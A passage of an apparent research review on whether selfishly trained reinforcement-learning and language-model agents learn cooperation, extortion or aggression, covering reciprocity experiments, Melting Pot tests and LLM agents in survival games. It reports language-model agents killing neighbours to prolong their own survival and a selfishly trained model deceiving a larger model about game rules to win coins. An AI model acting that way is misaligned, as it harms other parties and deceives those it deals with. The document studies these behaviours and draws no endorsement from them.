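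1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response. This is in-context learning, meaning that the agent's behavior adapts to what has happened in the game while its network stays the same.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making it worthwhile for a partner to cooperate while taking more than an equal share.
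3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Both became more cooperative within each game, and further training strengthened the change.

Extortion can be a form of partial reciprocity. For example, an agent might always defect after its partner defects, but cooperate only 70% of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates then gets an average of 0.4 points per round, while the extorting agent gets 1.3. The partner would get nothing by always defecting, so an agent that adapts to its partner will cooperate even though it earns less than the extorting agent.

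When two such agents meet, each has a degree of reciprocity of 0.7, above the threshold of 1/2, so each earns more by cooperating more, and mutual exploitation can't last long. The agents in the experiment had more complicated policies, but the example shows how the pressure each exerts for its own benefit can push both towards full cooperation.

In the main experiment, all these stages happened together. The random strategies kept rewarding agents for adapting during a game, which made them open to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion then led to cooperation. Two further tests support this explanation. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies and trained agents only against another learner, the agents ended up defecting. Agents also defected when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but told each agent who its partner was. An agent with that information could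 learn a separate policy of always defecting against learners, without having to adapt to them during the game.

Both learning methods that Weis and colleagues tried led to cooperation in the main experiment. One was independent learning with A2C. The other trained a network to predict what would happen next and used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead. In the staged experiment, cooperation was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extorting agents started to cooperate, but some later went back to defecting.

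These results are strong evidence that selfish reward doesn't have to lead to defection, since the researchers changed only the partners. But the same agents would have a reason to exploit a partner that couldn't exploit them back. In the second stage, the A2C agent earned about 1.25 points per round against the frozen agent, compared with 1 point for mutual cooperation. The cooperation may therefore depend on both agents being able to extort each other.

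It may also be vulnerable to mistakes. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) examined agents that infer each other's intentions when actions sometimes go wrong. A mistake can make one agent retaliate, and the other then correctly infers hostility and retaliates too. Two such agents can end up permanently hostile, whereas one playing against tit-for-tat recovers. Weis and colleagues' agents learned differently, so this is only a possible weakness for them.

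### Random stakes in other agents' rewards

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed the agents' rewards during training, then tested the agents with selfish reward. McKee and colleagues had given each agent a permanent target split, whereas Baker drew new preferences for every game:

1. Divide the agents at random into groups, some of which may contain only one agent.
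2. Within each group, draw random weights that determine how much each agent's reward depends on its own score and on the others' scores.
3. Show each agent a noisy version of these weights.
4. Draw a separate level of noise for each agent and tell it how unreliable its information is.

In the two-player experiment, the payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, −2 for cooperating with a defector and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. Cooperating therefore lowered an agent's own score by 2 points and raised its partner's by 4. During training, each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round, so games lasted ten rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, an agent would score 20 points on average by always cooperating and 4 by always defecting.

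If an agent puts weight w on its partner's score and 1 − w on its own, it gains from cooperating in a single round when 4w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/3. Under Baker's rules, about half of the two-player games had no sharing. In the rest, an agent's weight was above 1/3 about three-quarters of the time. So only some of the partners an agent met had an immediate reason to cooperate.

An agent that doesn't know whether it shares rewards with its partner can learn something from how the partner behaves. Baker expected this to make agents respond to cooperation and defection. In the tests, agents received only their own score, knew this for certain, and played exactly ten rounds.

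Agents trained on selfish reward alone always defected. Those trained with random preferences cooperated with each other and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they showed some reciprocity. Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one extra time in ten rounds, which is a fairly lenient criterion.

Reciprocity never emerged when group members shared rewards equally and knew exactly who was in their group. An agent in a group of two then put a weight of 1/2 on each member's reward, so it gained by cooperating whatever its partner did. An agent outside any group did best by defecting unless its partner reciprocated. Agents could choose between cooperating and defecting without paying attention to their partners' behavior.

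The kind of uncertainty also mattered. When Baker gave both agents the same noisy information, they learned to defect. When they received different information of equal reliability, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity was strongest when both the information and its reliability differed. It also depended on occasionally replacing an agent with an earlier version of its policy, which gave the others more varied partners.

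In a three-player version, two agents played in each round while the third watched. Agents trained with uncertainty learned to defect more against a player they had only seen defecting against others, a simple form of reputation. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned this.

Because Baker changed the reward during training, the agents were not strictly selfish. The tests don't show whether their cooperation would have survived further training on selfish reward alone. But many of the training games already used selfish reward, so the policies had to earn reward in those games too.

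Cooperation between some agents can also come at another's expense. In Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for only two of three agents, agents gain a point for each step they survive and lose 100 when they die. They can eat food or attack each other. When agents were trained on selfish reward, deaths were spread fairly evenly among them. Agents trained with random preferences earned more and died less often than these agents, but up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, because the other two had learned to work together to keep it away from the food. Looking only at how the two allies treated each other would give a misleading picture of restraint.

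Random preferences also led to cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest, but uncertainty made no difference there. Training with varied stakes in others' rewards was enough to produce cooperation in these games, so the two-player explanation for reciprocity may not apply to them.

### Learned reputation

Reputation can make reciprocity work among agents that rarely meet the same partner twice in a row. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn both how to judge others and how to act on those judgments. Each of ten agents gives every other a score between −1 and 1, and updates it using its neighbors' scores and its own last two encounters with that agent. The agents learn how to update scores from their rewards in the game, and the researchers didn't specify in advance that a high score should mean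 good behavior.

Song and colleagues used a donation game in which one agent can give up 0.3 points to give another 0.5. The agents learned to donate often, especially in networks where a few agents had many neighbors. Cooperation fell when the researchers removed gossip, and failed completely when they removed direct experience. In an easier version where donors gave up only 0.1 points, selfish agents trained with PPO and no reputation system learned not to donate. The new method brought only a moderate improvement in the game Coins.

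The agents didn't always learn reciprocal rules. When all ten were neighbors, they tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and cooperate with those they had defected against. This may still spread the benefits, but it doesn't reward cooperation as tit-for-tat does. One trained agent cooperated slightly less with partners that always cooperated and more with those that responded to its reputation.

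Song and colleagues trained agents on game reward and also trained them to keep their judgments close to their neighbors' average. The second kind of training encourages agreement about reputations, not concern for others' rewards, but it still gives these agents help that ordinary selfish agents don't get.

### Valuing the partner's position

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, left the reward unchanged and altered how an agent evaluates its actions. The agent learns a function Q that estimates its own long-run reward from each pair of actions. It also predicts how its partner will respond, then uses the same function to estimate what the outcome would be worth if the two swapped places:

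$$Q^C(a_i,a_j)=Q(a_i,a_j)+\alpha\,Q(\hat a_j,a_i)$$

Here aᵢ is the agent's action, aⱼ the partner's action, âⱼ the predicted response, and α the weight on the partner's position. The full version also includes the state of the game.

In one round with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the start of the report (3, 0, 4 and 1) and α = 1, the agent values cooperating at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4 if its partner will cooperate. If the partner will defect, it values cooperating at 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting at 1 + 1 = 2. It therefore cooperates in both cases, which makes it easy to exploit. Against a selfish PPO learner, such an agent averaged 0.7 and the learner averaged 3.7.

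Morri and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second policy, which subtracts the value of the partner's position instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating. If the partner's actions turn out too much worse for the agent than expected, the agent switches to the second policy for a fixed number of steps, then cooperates again. The table shows the pair's total reward when both agents learned at the same time. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less.

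| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO learners | PPO learner with switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 16.8 |

The PPO learner was selfish in every case, and changing only its partner was enough to make it cooperate in the first two games. The switching agent differs because its designers built both concern for the partner and a willingness to harm it into how the agent evaluates actions.

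Punishment worked less well in a small two-player version of Cleanup, where agents can temporarily remove each other by zapping them with a beam. Pairs of purely cooperative agents tried to zap each other about 11,000 times over training, while switching agents paired with PPO learners attempted about 60,000 zaps. The PPO learners did somewhat more cleaning, but the total reward was 16, compared with 18 when their partners were purely cooperative and 14 when both agents used PPO. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Morri and colleagues tested only two players, so it was always clear whom to punish. That would be harder to work out in a group of five.

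### Changes to reward and changes to partners

The methods differ in how far they depart from training a selfish agent in the ordinary way.

| Agents | Reward in training | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and Plotkin's population | Selfish | Partners learn at different speeds |
| Weis and colleagues' agents | Selfish | Half of the games are against random fixed strategies |
| PPO learner with Morri and colleagues' agent | Selfish | Partner rewards cooperation and punishes defection |
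| LOLA agents | Selfish | Learning rule anticipates the partner's learning |
| Song and colleagues' agents | Selfish, with added pressure to agree about reputations | Agents share and learn judgments of others |
| Morri and colleagues' switching agent | Selfish | Agent also values its partner's position |
| Baker's agents | Random shares of others' rewards | Selfish reward only in the tests |

The first three rows are the most direct evidence on the training claim, because the agents had selfish rewards and no special mechanism for cooperating. They show that mutual defection between selfish agents depends on their training partners as well as their reward. Training two copies of an agent against each other is convenient, but a selfish agent can equally be trained against many different partners.

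Neither cooperation nor defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma directly shows whether an agent has a competitive drive. In the version where helping lowers an agent's own reward and raises its partner's, a defector refuses to help but takes nothing its partner already has. Mutual defection is therefore weaker evidence for a competitive drive than attacks in Gathering, and cooperation is weaker evidence against one than holding fire in that game. Extortion and the alliances in Oasis are closer to competition as defined here, and both appeared in agents that also learned to cooperate.

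### Evolving a concern for others

When cooperation does depend on changing the reward, a designer usually has to choose the change. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the change could evolve instead. The agents played Cleanup and Harvest with the fining beam, in groups of five drawn from a population of 50.

Each agent had a small reward network that turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. Agents learned their policies within their lifetimes, while evolution changed the reward networks more slowly by copying successful ones with small random changes. The researchers compared different ways of forming groups and of deciding which networks counted as successful.

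| Grouping | Reward network | Basis for selecting the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | Agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | None | – | No better than random grouping |
| By cooperativeness | One per agent | Agent's own score | Very high total rewards in both games |
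| Random | Same one for all five players | Group's total score | About as high as with hand-designed inequity aversion |

Selection on individual scores fails under random grouping because selfish agents benefit from altruistic ones. In the earlier example, where five players can each give up 1 point to produce 3 for the group, a contributor always finishes 1 point behind a non-contributor in the same group. Evolution therefore tends to copy the non-contributor's reward network, even though more contributors would make the group better off. In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks also fined each other more than agents with a shared network did.

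Once similar agents are grouped together, concern for others raises an agent's own score, because five contributors get 2 points each and five non-contributors get nothing. A shared reward network has a similar effect, because its survival depends on the group's total score, which falls if the network makes one player exploit the others.

Both successful methods still depend partly on the designers' choices. Wang and colleagues had to measure cooperativeness in order to group agents by it. In Cleanup they counted how often an agent cleaned, but in Harvest they treated a below-average score as a sign of cooperation, and an agent could also score low because it was bad at collecting apples. With the shared network, they selected for the group's total reward. They also let every agent see the others' rewards.

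But the researchers didn't specify what the agents should care about, and evolution produced different results in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. The networks for Harvest combined two strong influences with opposite signs, which the researchers think may have been necessary to stop others from over-harvesting. A version of the networks that used agents' expected rewards instead of their recent ones did worse and was less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict rewards accurately.

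## Whether restraint survives unfamiliar partners

In most experiments so far, agents played with the same co-players they had trained with, so their cooperation may be only a habit that suits those co-players. Suppose two agents train in Cleanup until one always cleans the river and the other always eats apples. The eater has never had to clean, so if another eater replaces its partner, no apples grow, though neither agent has become greedier.

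Aggression, like restraint, can be a habit learned from training partners. An agent that trained among attackers may fire at a stranger that would have left it alone. Training with varied partners can make agents less reliant on either habit, but most agents train in a fixed group. Tests with strangers can therefore weaken evidence for or against default competitive drives.

### How Melting Pot works

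*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the main test of this kind. In Melting Pot, the substrate is the physical part of a game, such as its map and rules. The agents under test are the focal population, and the strangers they meet are the background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular background population.

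A test has four steps:

1. Train a group of agents on the substrate, without the strangers.
2. Fill some of the places in the game by drawing agents at random from this group. The same agent can fill more than one place.
3. Fill the remaining places with strangers, which the researchers have trained separately to behave in a certain way, such as never cleaning the river.
4. Let them play without further training, and average the rewards of the focal agents only.

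The focal agents outnumber the strangers in resident mode and are the minority in visitor mode. A third kind of test, called universalization, uses copies of one agent in every place to find out what happens if everybody behaves the same way.

Raw rewards differ greatly between games, so the researchers rescale them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\bar R-\bar R_{\text{worst}}}{\bar R_{\text{best}}-\bar R_{\text{worst}}}$$

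Here R̄ is the focal agents' average reward. The worst result usually comes from agents that act at random, and the best from an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario.

The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues compared three learning methods: A3C, V-MPO (a newer general-purpose method), and OPRE (designed for games with several agents). They trained a selfish version of each and a version that received the average reward of all the players. Each version had only one training run per substrate, so small differences between versions mean little.

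### Restraint among over-harvesters

In the open version of Harvest, the strangers fire readily at other players and strip patches of apples. The table shows the average number of apples per focal agent for V-MPO, the method that did best overall.

| Players | Selfish | Shared reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 agents from the training group | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| 14 focal agents and 2 strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
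| 10 focal agents and 6 strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| 16 copies of one agent | 16.3 | 65.9 | 30.3 |

The selfish agents collected about 16 apples each whoever they played with, probably because they stripped the map of apples every time. In their own group they did worse than agents acting at random. The shared-reward agents did four times as well as the selfish ones in training, but collected 63% fewer apples when two strangers joined them. With six strangers, they did worse than the selfish agents.

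The strangers' greed and firing could account for the whole fall, so the fall doesn't show that the agents' restraint broke down. The random agents lost 66% of their apples when the two strangers arrived, even though their own behavior can't have changed.

The open Harvest game in *SocialJax* fits this explanation. A single over-harvester was enough to hurt the others badly, and Guo and colleagues found that the cooperative agents generally kept holding back in its presence, even though they no longer benefited from doing so.

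Rescaling hides the loss because it sets the best result among the agents tested to 1 and the worst to 0, so agents can get a perfect score even after losing most of the benefit of cooperation. With two strangers, the shared-reward agents had the best result (24.5) and the random agents had the worst (10.1). The shared-reward agents therefore score 1, and the selfish agents score (16.2 − 10.1)/(24.5 − 10.1) = 0.42.

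On a map where one agent can defend a room full of apples, the selfish agents scored far higher than the shared-reward agents. The selfish agents averaged 99.4 in training, 96.8 with two strangers and 81.2 when four of them joined twelve strangers. The shared-reward agents averaged 26.1, 26.0 and 4.7. Earlier experiments found that selfish agents can learn to guard a room and then harvest it carefully, which would explain these results. If so, the careful harvesting that held up best among strangers depended on shooting intruders.

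### Cleanup with free riders

In Cleanup, agents can fail with strangers because they have divided up the work too rigidly. The next table again gives apples per focal agent for V-MPO.

| Players | Selfish | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 agents from the training group | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| 4 focal agents and 3 strangers that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| 3 focal agents and 4 strangers that clean and rarely eat | 280.5 | 354.5 |
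| 6 focal agents and 1 stranger that cleans if another agent does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| 7 copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

With three free riders in the group, the shared-reward agents collected 85% fewer apples. This was partly because the free riders ate some of them, but the last row suggests another cause. When all seven players were copies of one agent, the average fell by 93%, although there were no strangers to exploit them. The agents had probably specialized, so a group of copies contained too many cleaners or too many eaters. Drawing agents at random can also unbalance a group, as with McKee and colleagues' altruists. In Harvest, copying one agent made no difference, because every agent can hold back in the same way.

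The selfish agents got nothing in training, but did well when strangers cleaned for them. Selfish OPRE agents collected more in this scenario than the shared-reward version, 330.6 compared with 290.7. This is free-riding, but it did little harm because these strangers kept cleaning and hardly ate. Agapiou and colleagues point out that eating the apples is also best for the group in this case.

### Where shared reward hurt

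Averaged over the games in the 2021 tests, selfish agents did better than shared-reward agents. The difference was especially large in an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents collect tokens that represent cooperation or defection and then zap one another to start an encounter. The table gives the average reward for A3C.

| Players | Selfish | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 agents from the training group | 7.1 | 20.0 |
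| 6 focal agents and 2 strangers that defect | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 focal agent and 7 strangers that cooperate | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 focal agent and 7 strangers that cooperate until a partner has defected twice | 52.3 | 8.7 |

Leibo and colleagues attribute similar results in other games to shared-reward agents learning only to cooperate, which leaves them open to exploitation. That explanation fits the second row but not the third, where nobody exploited them. The game's rules may be part of the reason. When one cooperator zaps another, the zapped agent leaves the game for 200 steps. An agent that had learned to let its teammates start the encounters could spend much of the episode out of play.

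The selfish agents' results are consistent with defecting against strangers that would have cooperated. In training they got about a third as much reward as the shared-reward agents, and mutual defection yields a third as much as mutual cooperation. But we can't tell from the 52.3 in the last row when, or whether, the visitor defected. Leibo and colleagues think the best policy in that scenario is probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect, when it is too late for the strangers to retaliate.

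### Peace between selfish agents in Territory

Territory: Rooms offers better evidence of peaceful behavior by selfish agents. Nine agents start in separate rooms and earn reward from the walls they claim. An agent can break into a neighbor's room and shoot the neighbor, which removes the neighbor for the rest of the episode and frees its walls for others to claim. An attacker can therefore gain reward, but the damage can also set off fighting that leaves everyone worse off.

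Selfish A3C agents scored an average of 236.3 in training and 230.2 when all nine players were copies of one agent. Leibo and colleagues expected overly aggressive policies to do very badly among copies of themselves, so these agents had probably learned to keep mostly to their own rooms. They still averaged 186.4 when an aggressive stranger took one of the nine places. A single agent among eight aggressive strangers scored only 27.3, while an exploiter trained for that scenario scored 273.4.

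The peace therefore seems to have survived one attacker, but these agents were poorly prepared for many attackers. Not every selfish group did well. Selfish V-MPO agents averaged 54.4 in training, perhaps because they fought or because they were bad at claiming walls. Without a count of attacks, these scores are only suggestive evidence against the training claim.

### Revised tests and the 2023 contest

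Agapiou and colleagues released Melting Pot 2.0 in 2022, with more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and ran each method three times per substrate. Selfish agents again did better overall, but shared-reward agents did best in Cleanup, open Harvest, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma result reverses the earlier one.

The ranking of methods also changed. V-MPO came first and A3C last in 2021, but a revised A3C came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a component they added to A3C that rescales rewards during training, which V-MPO already had. So a technical change unrelated to agents' motives can determine which method looks most cooperative.

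In 2023, researchers held a public contest using four of the games: Cleanup, Territory: Rooms, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a berry-growing game called Allelopathic Harvest. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues report in *Melting Pot Contest* (2024) that 23 teams reached the final stage, which had 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier results. The winning entry used no learning and followed a separate set of rules that its programmers had written for each game.

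In Territory: Rooms, the winning agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots that claimed nearby walls. They treated any neighbor that didn't do the same as a stranger, then tried to get close enough to shoot it. They made no exception for peaceful strangers, although two practice scenarios included strangers that did nothing. In Cleanup, the two agents assigned to clean left the river once they saw enough other players in it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents preferred defection tokens.

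High-scoring teams often left the strangers with low rewards. In one recording, two focal agents killed the only stranger and then shared its territory. Trivedi and colleagues found the problem was worse in hand-written policies than in learned ones. The winner's attacks are evidence about what the contest rewarded and give some support to the incentive claim in these games, but they don't support the training claim, because people chose the rules.

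In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the entries' social abilities from their general competence. They kept seven of the labels that describe what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Their model gives each entry an ability for each demand, and a "base chance" that replaces the ability when a scenario lacks that demand. The expected score is the product of the resulting seven numbers. For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.95⁶ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44 in a scenario that demands only reciprocity.

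The top entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leaders may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation wasn't needed. However, this result comes partly from how the model is built. In the example, an entry with a reciprocity of 0.9 but a base chance of 0.85 would score only 0.34, because the model multiplies by the base chance six times. Many of the demands were also rare, so the estimates of individual abilities are uncertain.

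More recent work still uses these tests. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) compares training methods on five Melting Pot tasks by the focal agents' rescaled reward. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that its method did better than the alternatives in two-player Coop Mining with three partners it had not trained with. Both papers concern how well agents adapt to strangers, not whether they treat those strangers well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest's successor, which tests language-model agents.

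*SocialJax* makes experiments much faster. A billion steps of Coins take about 3 hours, compared with about 150 using a standard training library with Melting Pot. Guo and colleagues mix cooperative and selfish agents in different proportions rather than using a large set of unfamiliar partners. In Cleanup, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated. In Harvest with two rooms, severe damage required more than one selfish agent, because a lone agent that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other.

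### Telling restraint from exploitation

A high Melting Pot score means the focal agents earned a lot compared with other agents in the same scenarios. They may have done so by cooperating, free-riding or removing the strangers. Some scenarios favor attacking peaceful strangers. In one version of Territory, the stranger seldom fires, but Leibo and colleagues say the right response is often to shoot it early so that the others can divide the map. Melting Pot 2.0 has a Harvest scenario with strangers that never fire but strip patches, and it recommends shooting them when they come too close.

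Rescaling can also make defection look like success. In Coins, all the methods in Melting Pot 2.0 got high scores although none had learned to cooperate, because random agents did so badly that the other agents looked good by comparison.

The most obvious measure to add is the strangers' own reward. Leibo and colleagues measured it in scenarios where the focal agents were not the majority, and strangers generally earned more alongside shared-reward agents than alongside selfish ones. To judge whether the focal agents harmed the strangers, researchers also need a baseline, such as what the strangers earn when more agents of their own kind replace the focal agents. Equality among the strangers is a poor substitute, since it stays high if the focal agents harm them all equally.

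Counting cooperative acts can also make selfish agents look more cooperative than they are. In Coins, Guo and colleagues count the coins that match the collector's own color. Selfish pairs took about 101 of these, compared with 164 for pairs with a common reward. But the selfish pairs' total reward was only 39, so they must also have taken about 62 coins of their partner's color, each of which lowered the total by 1. The pairs with a common reward took almost none of those.

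In games with a time-out beam, the most useful measure is how often an agent fires when it has a clear shot, counted separately for teammates and strangers. Researchers can distinguish several kinds of behavior by combining these firing rates with the strangers' reward and what happens to the last apples in each patch.

| Focal agents' behavior | Strangers' reward compared with baseline | Most likely explanation |
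|---|---|---|
| Seldom fire despite clear shots, and leave the last apples | Similar or higher | Restraint |
| Spare teammates but fire first at strangers, wherever they are | Lower | Attack on outsiders |
| Fire mainly at strangers about to take a last apple | Higher or lower | Policing the harvest |
| Seldom fire, but take apples that others leave to regrow | Lower | Free-riding |
| Fire often and miss | Similar | Lack of skill |

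## Sharing and attack among language-model agents

A language model already has habits when it starts a game, whereas the agents described so far begin with random behavior and learn only from the game. Developers first train the model to predict a huge amount of human text, including stories of sharing and fighting and explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then train it as an assistant, using example answers and ratings of its replies. Researchers can describe a game to the model in a written prompt, and it will usually choose a sensible first move.

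If a language-model agent shows restraint, the cause may be its prompt, its earlier training, the rules of the game or the reward it received while playing. That restraint is evidence about what the agent learns from the game only if researchers can rule out the prompt and the earlier training.

### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents gathering food on a grid. Agents use 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and each food source provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. It can give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no goal, not even survival.

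In simulations with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini-2.5-Flash tended to attack more when it shared less, and GPT-4.1-mini tried to reproduce and rarely shared. Masumori and Ikegami plotted these behaviors over time but gave no overall rates.

They then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift, first with the usual prompt and then with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

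| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game") | Shared ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that stands still can live for about 20 steps on 20 units of energy, and killing its neighbor at the start roughly doubles that. One attacker told its target, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." No food ever appeared, so the attack could only postpone the attacker's own death.

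Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to survival habits learned from human text, and say that larger models are more aggressive. Their own results fit this poorly. They count GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the larger models, but neither attacked. Avoiding death and killing for energy also don't seem to come from a single instinct. In another test, they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had attacked in half of its trials, went ahead every time, while Claude-3.5-Haiku, which never attacked, did so only a third of the time.

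The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, because the two-agent test had no version with food and the simulations with food had many more agents. Leibo and colleagues did isolate it in Gathering by varying the apple supply.

### Whether the wording invited attack

The prompt made attacking easy. It told agents that they could "attack and kill other agents" for energy, and the reply form had a space for naming a target on every turn. An agent in Gathering, by contrast, has to learn what its beam does. But the form also had a space for sharing, and models given the same prompt attacked in 0% to 83% of trials, depending on the model. Earlier training is the most likely reason. Changing "attack and kill" to "attack" or "attack and eliminate" had little effect in preliminary tests.

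The sentence about a game may have mattered more. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each condition probably had six trials, which would mean GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Wording can also produce restraint. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models among the four tested cooperated almost every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the actions Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two. Their cooperation depended on associations with the words that they had learned in earlier training.

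### What assistant training contributes

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistant training makes models more considerate towards other agents, using seven families of small open models at three stages of training. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see up to 40 past rounds.

| Game | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
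|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Taking less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Paying to help others | 54% | 14% | 10% |

In all three games, cooperation was lower after assistant training. Showing models 40 past rounds instead of two also reduced cooperation. Averaged over six games, the drop was 1 percentage point at the first stage and about 8 and 11 points at the two later stages.

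However, in the third game, the untrained assistants helped 54% of the time both when helping was highly beneficial and when its benefit was less than half as large, which looks more like guessing than generosity. Later training may have taught the models to follow the incentives, which favor defecting in a single round. Either way, these results do not support the idea that assistant training makes models hold back, at least for models of this size.

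### Training on selfish reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models in social dilemmas. They prompted each model to maximize its own points and rewarded it for doing so. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they named the actions A and B to keep the models from relying on familiar words. All the models initially scored above the payoff for mutual defection, but their scores gradually fell to that level.

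In another game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sees only its own hand. The agents exchange messages, then each claims some coins. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

Two agents divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other. If both agents claim all ten, each gets five, and over many rounds each averages 27.5 points. If the agent that values the coins more always gets all ten, each averages 50. Agents trained selfishly told each other the truth about their hands but then both claimed every coin, so they averaged 27.5.

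Selfish reward eroded cooperation in the models that cooperated at first. In Trust-and-Split and a similar game without messages, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back to it, while Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved straight to greedy play.

Selfish training also taught a small model to deceive. Piche and colleagues trained it against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. The larger model, set to low reasoning effort, accepted this.

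To restore cooperation, the researchers adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out than usual. Ordinary training strengthens actions with a positive advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

Here 1 is the agent, 2 is its partner, t is the current round, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing recently. Suppose an action is worth −1 to the agent and 3 to its partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the sum is 2, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 2 = 4.4, so training makes the action more likely. If the sum is −2, the total is −6.4 and training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to help its partner only when it has been doing well itself.

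The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent's training | Playing a copy of itself | Playing a selfishly trained agent | Selfish agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both agents' total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the total reward produced the most cooperation but left agents easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and lost little to selfish ones. A new selfish model trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating with that agent earned it more reward.

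Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in this game still ended in greed. The method also failed on a model from another family, though the researchers didn't adjust its settings for that model, and it needs the partner's advantages during training. Adding older copies of the agent as partners was not enough without the extra term. Weis and colleagues did get small networks to cooperate under selfish reward by varying their partners, but the random strategies in that experiment were probably much more varied than older copies of one agent.

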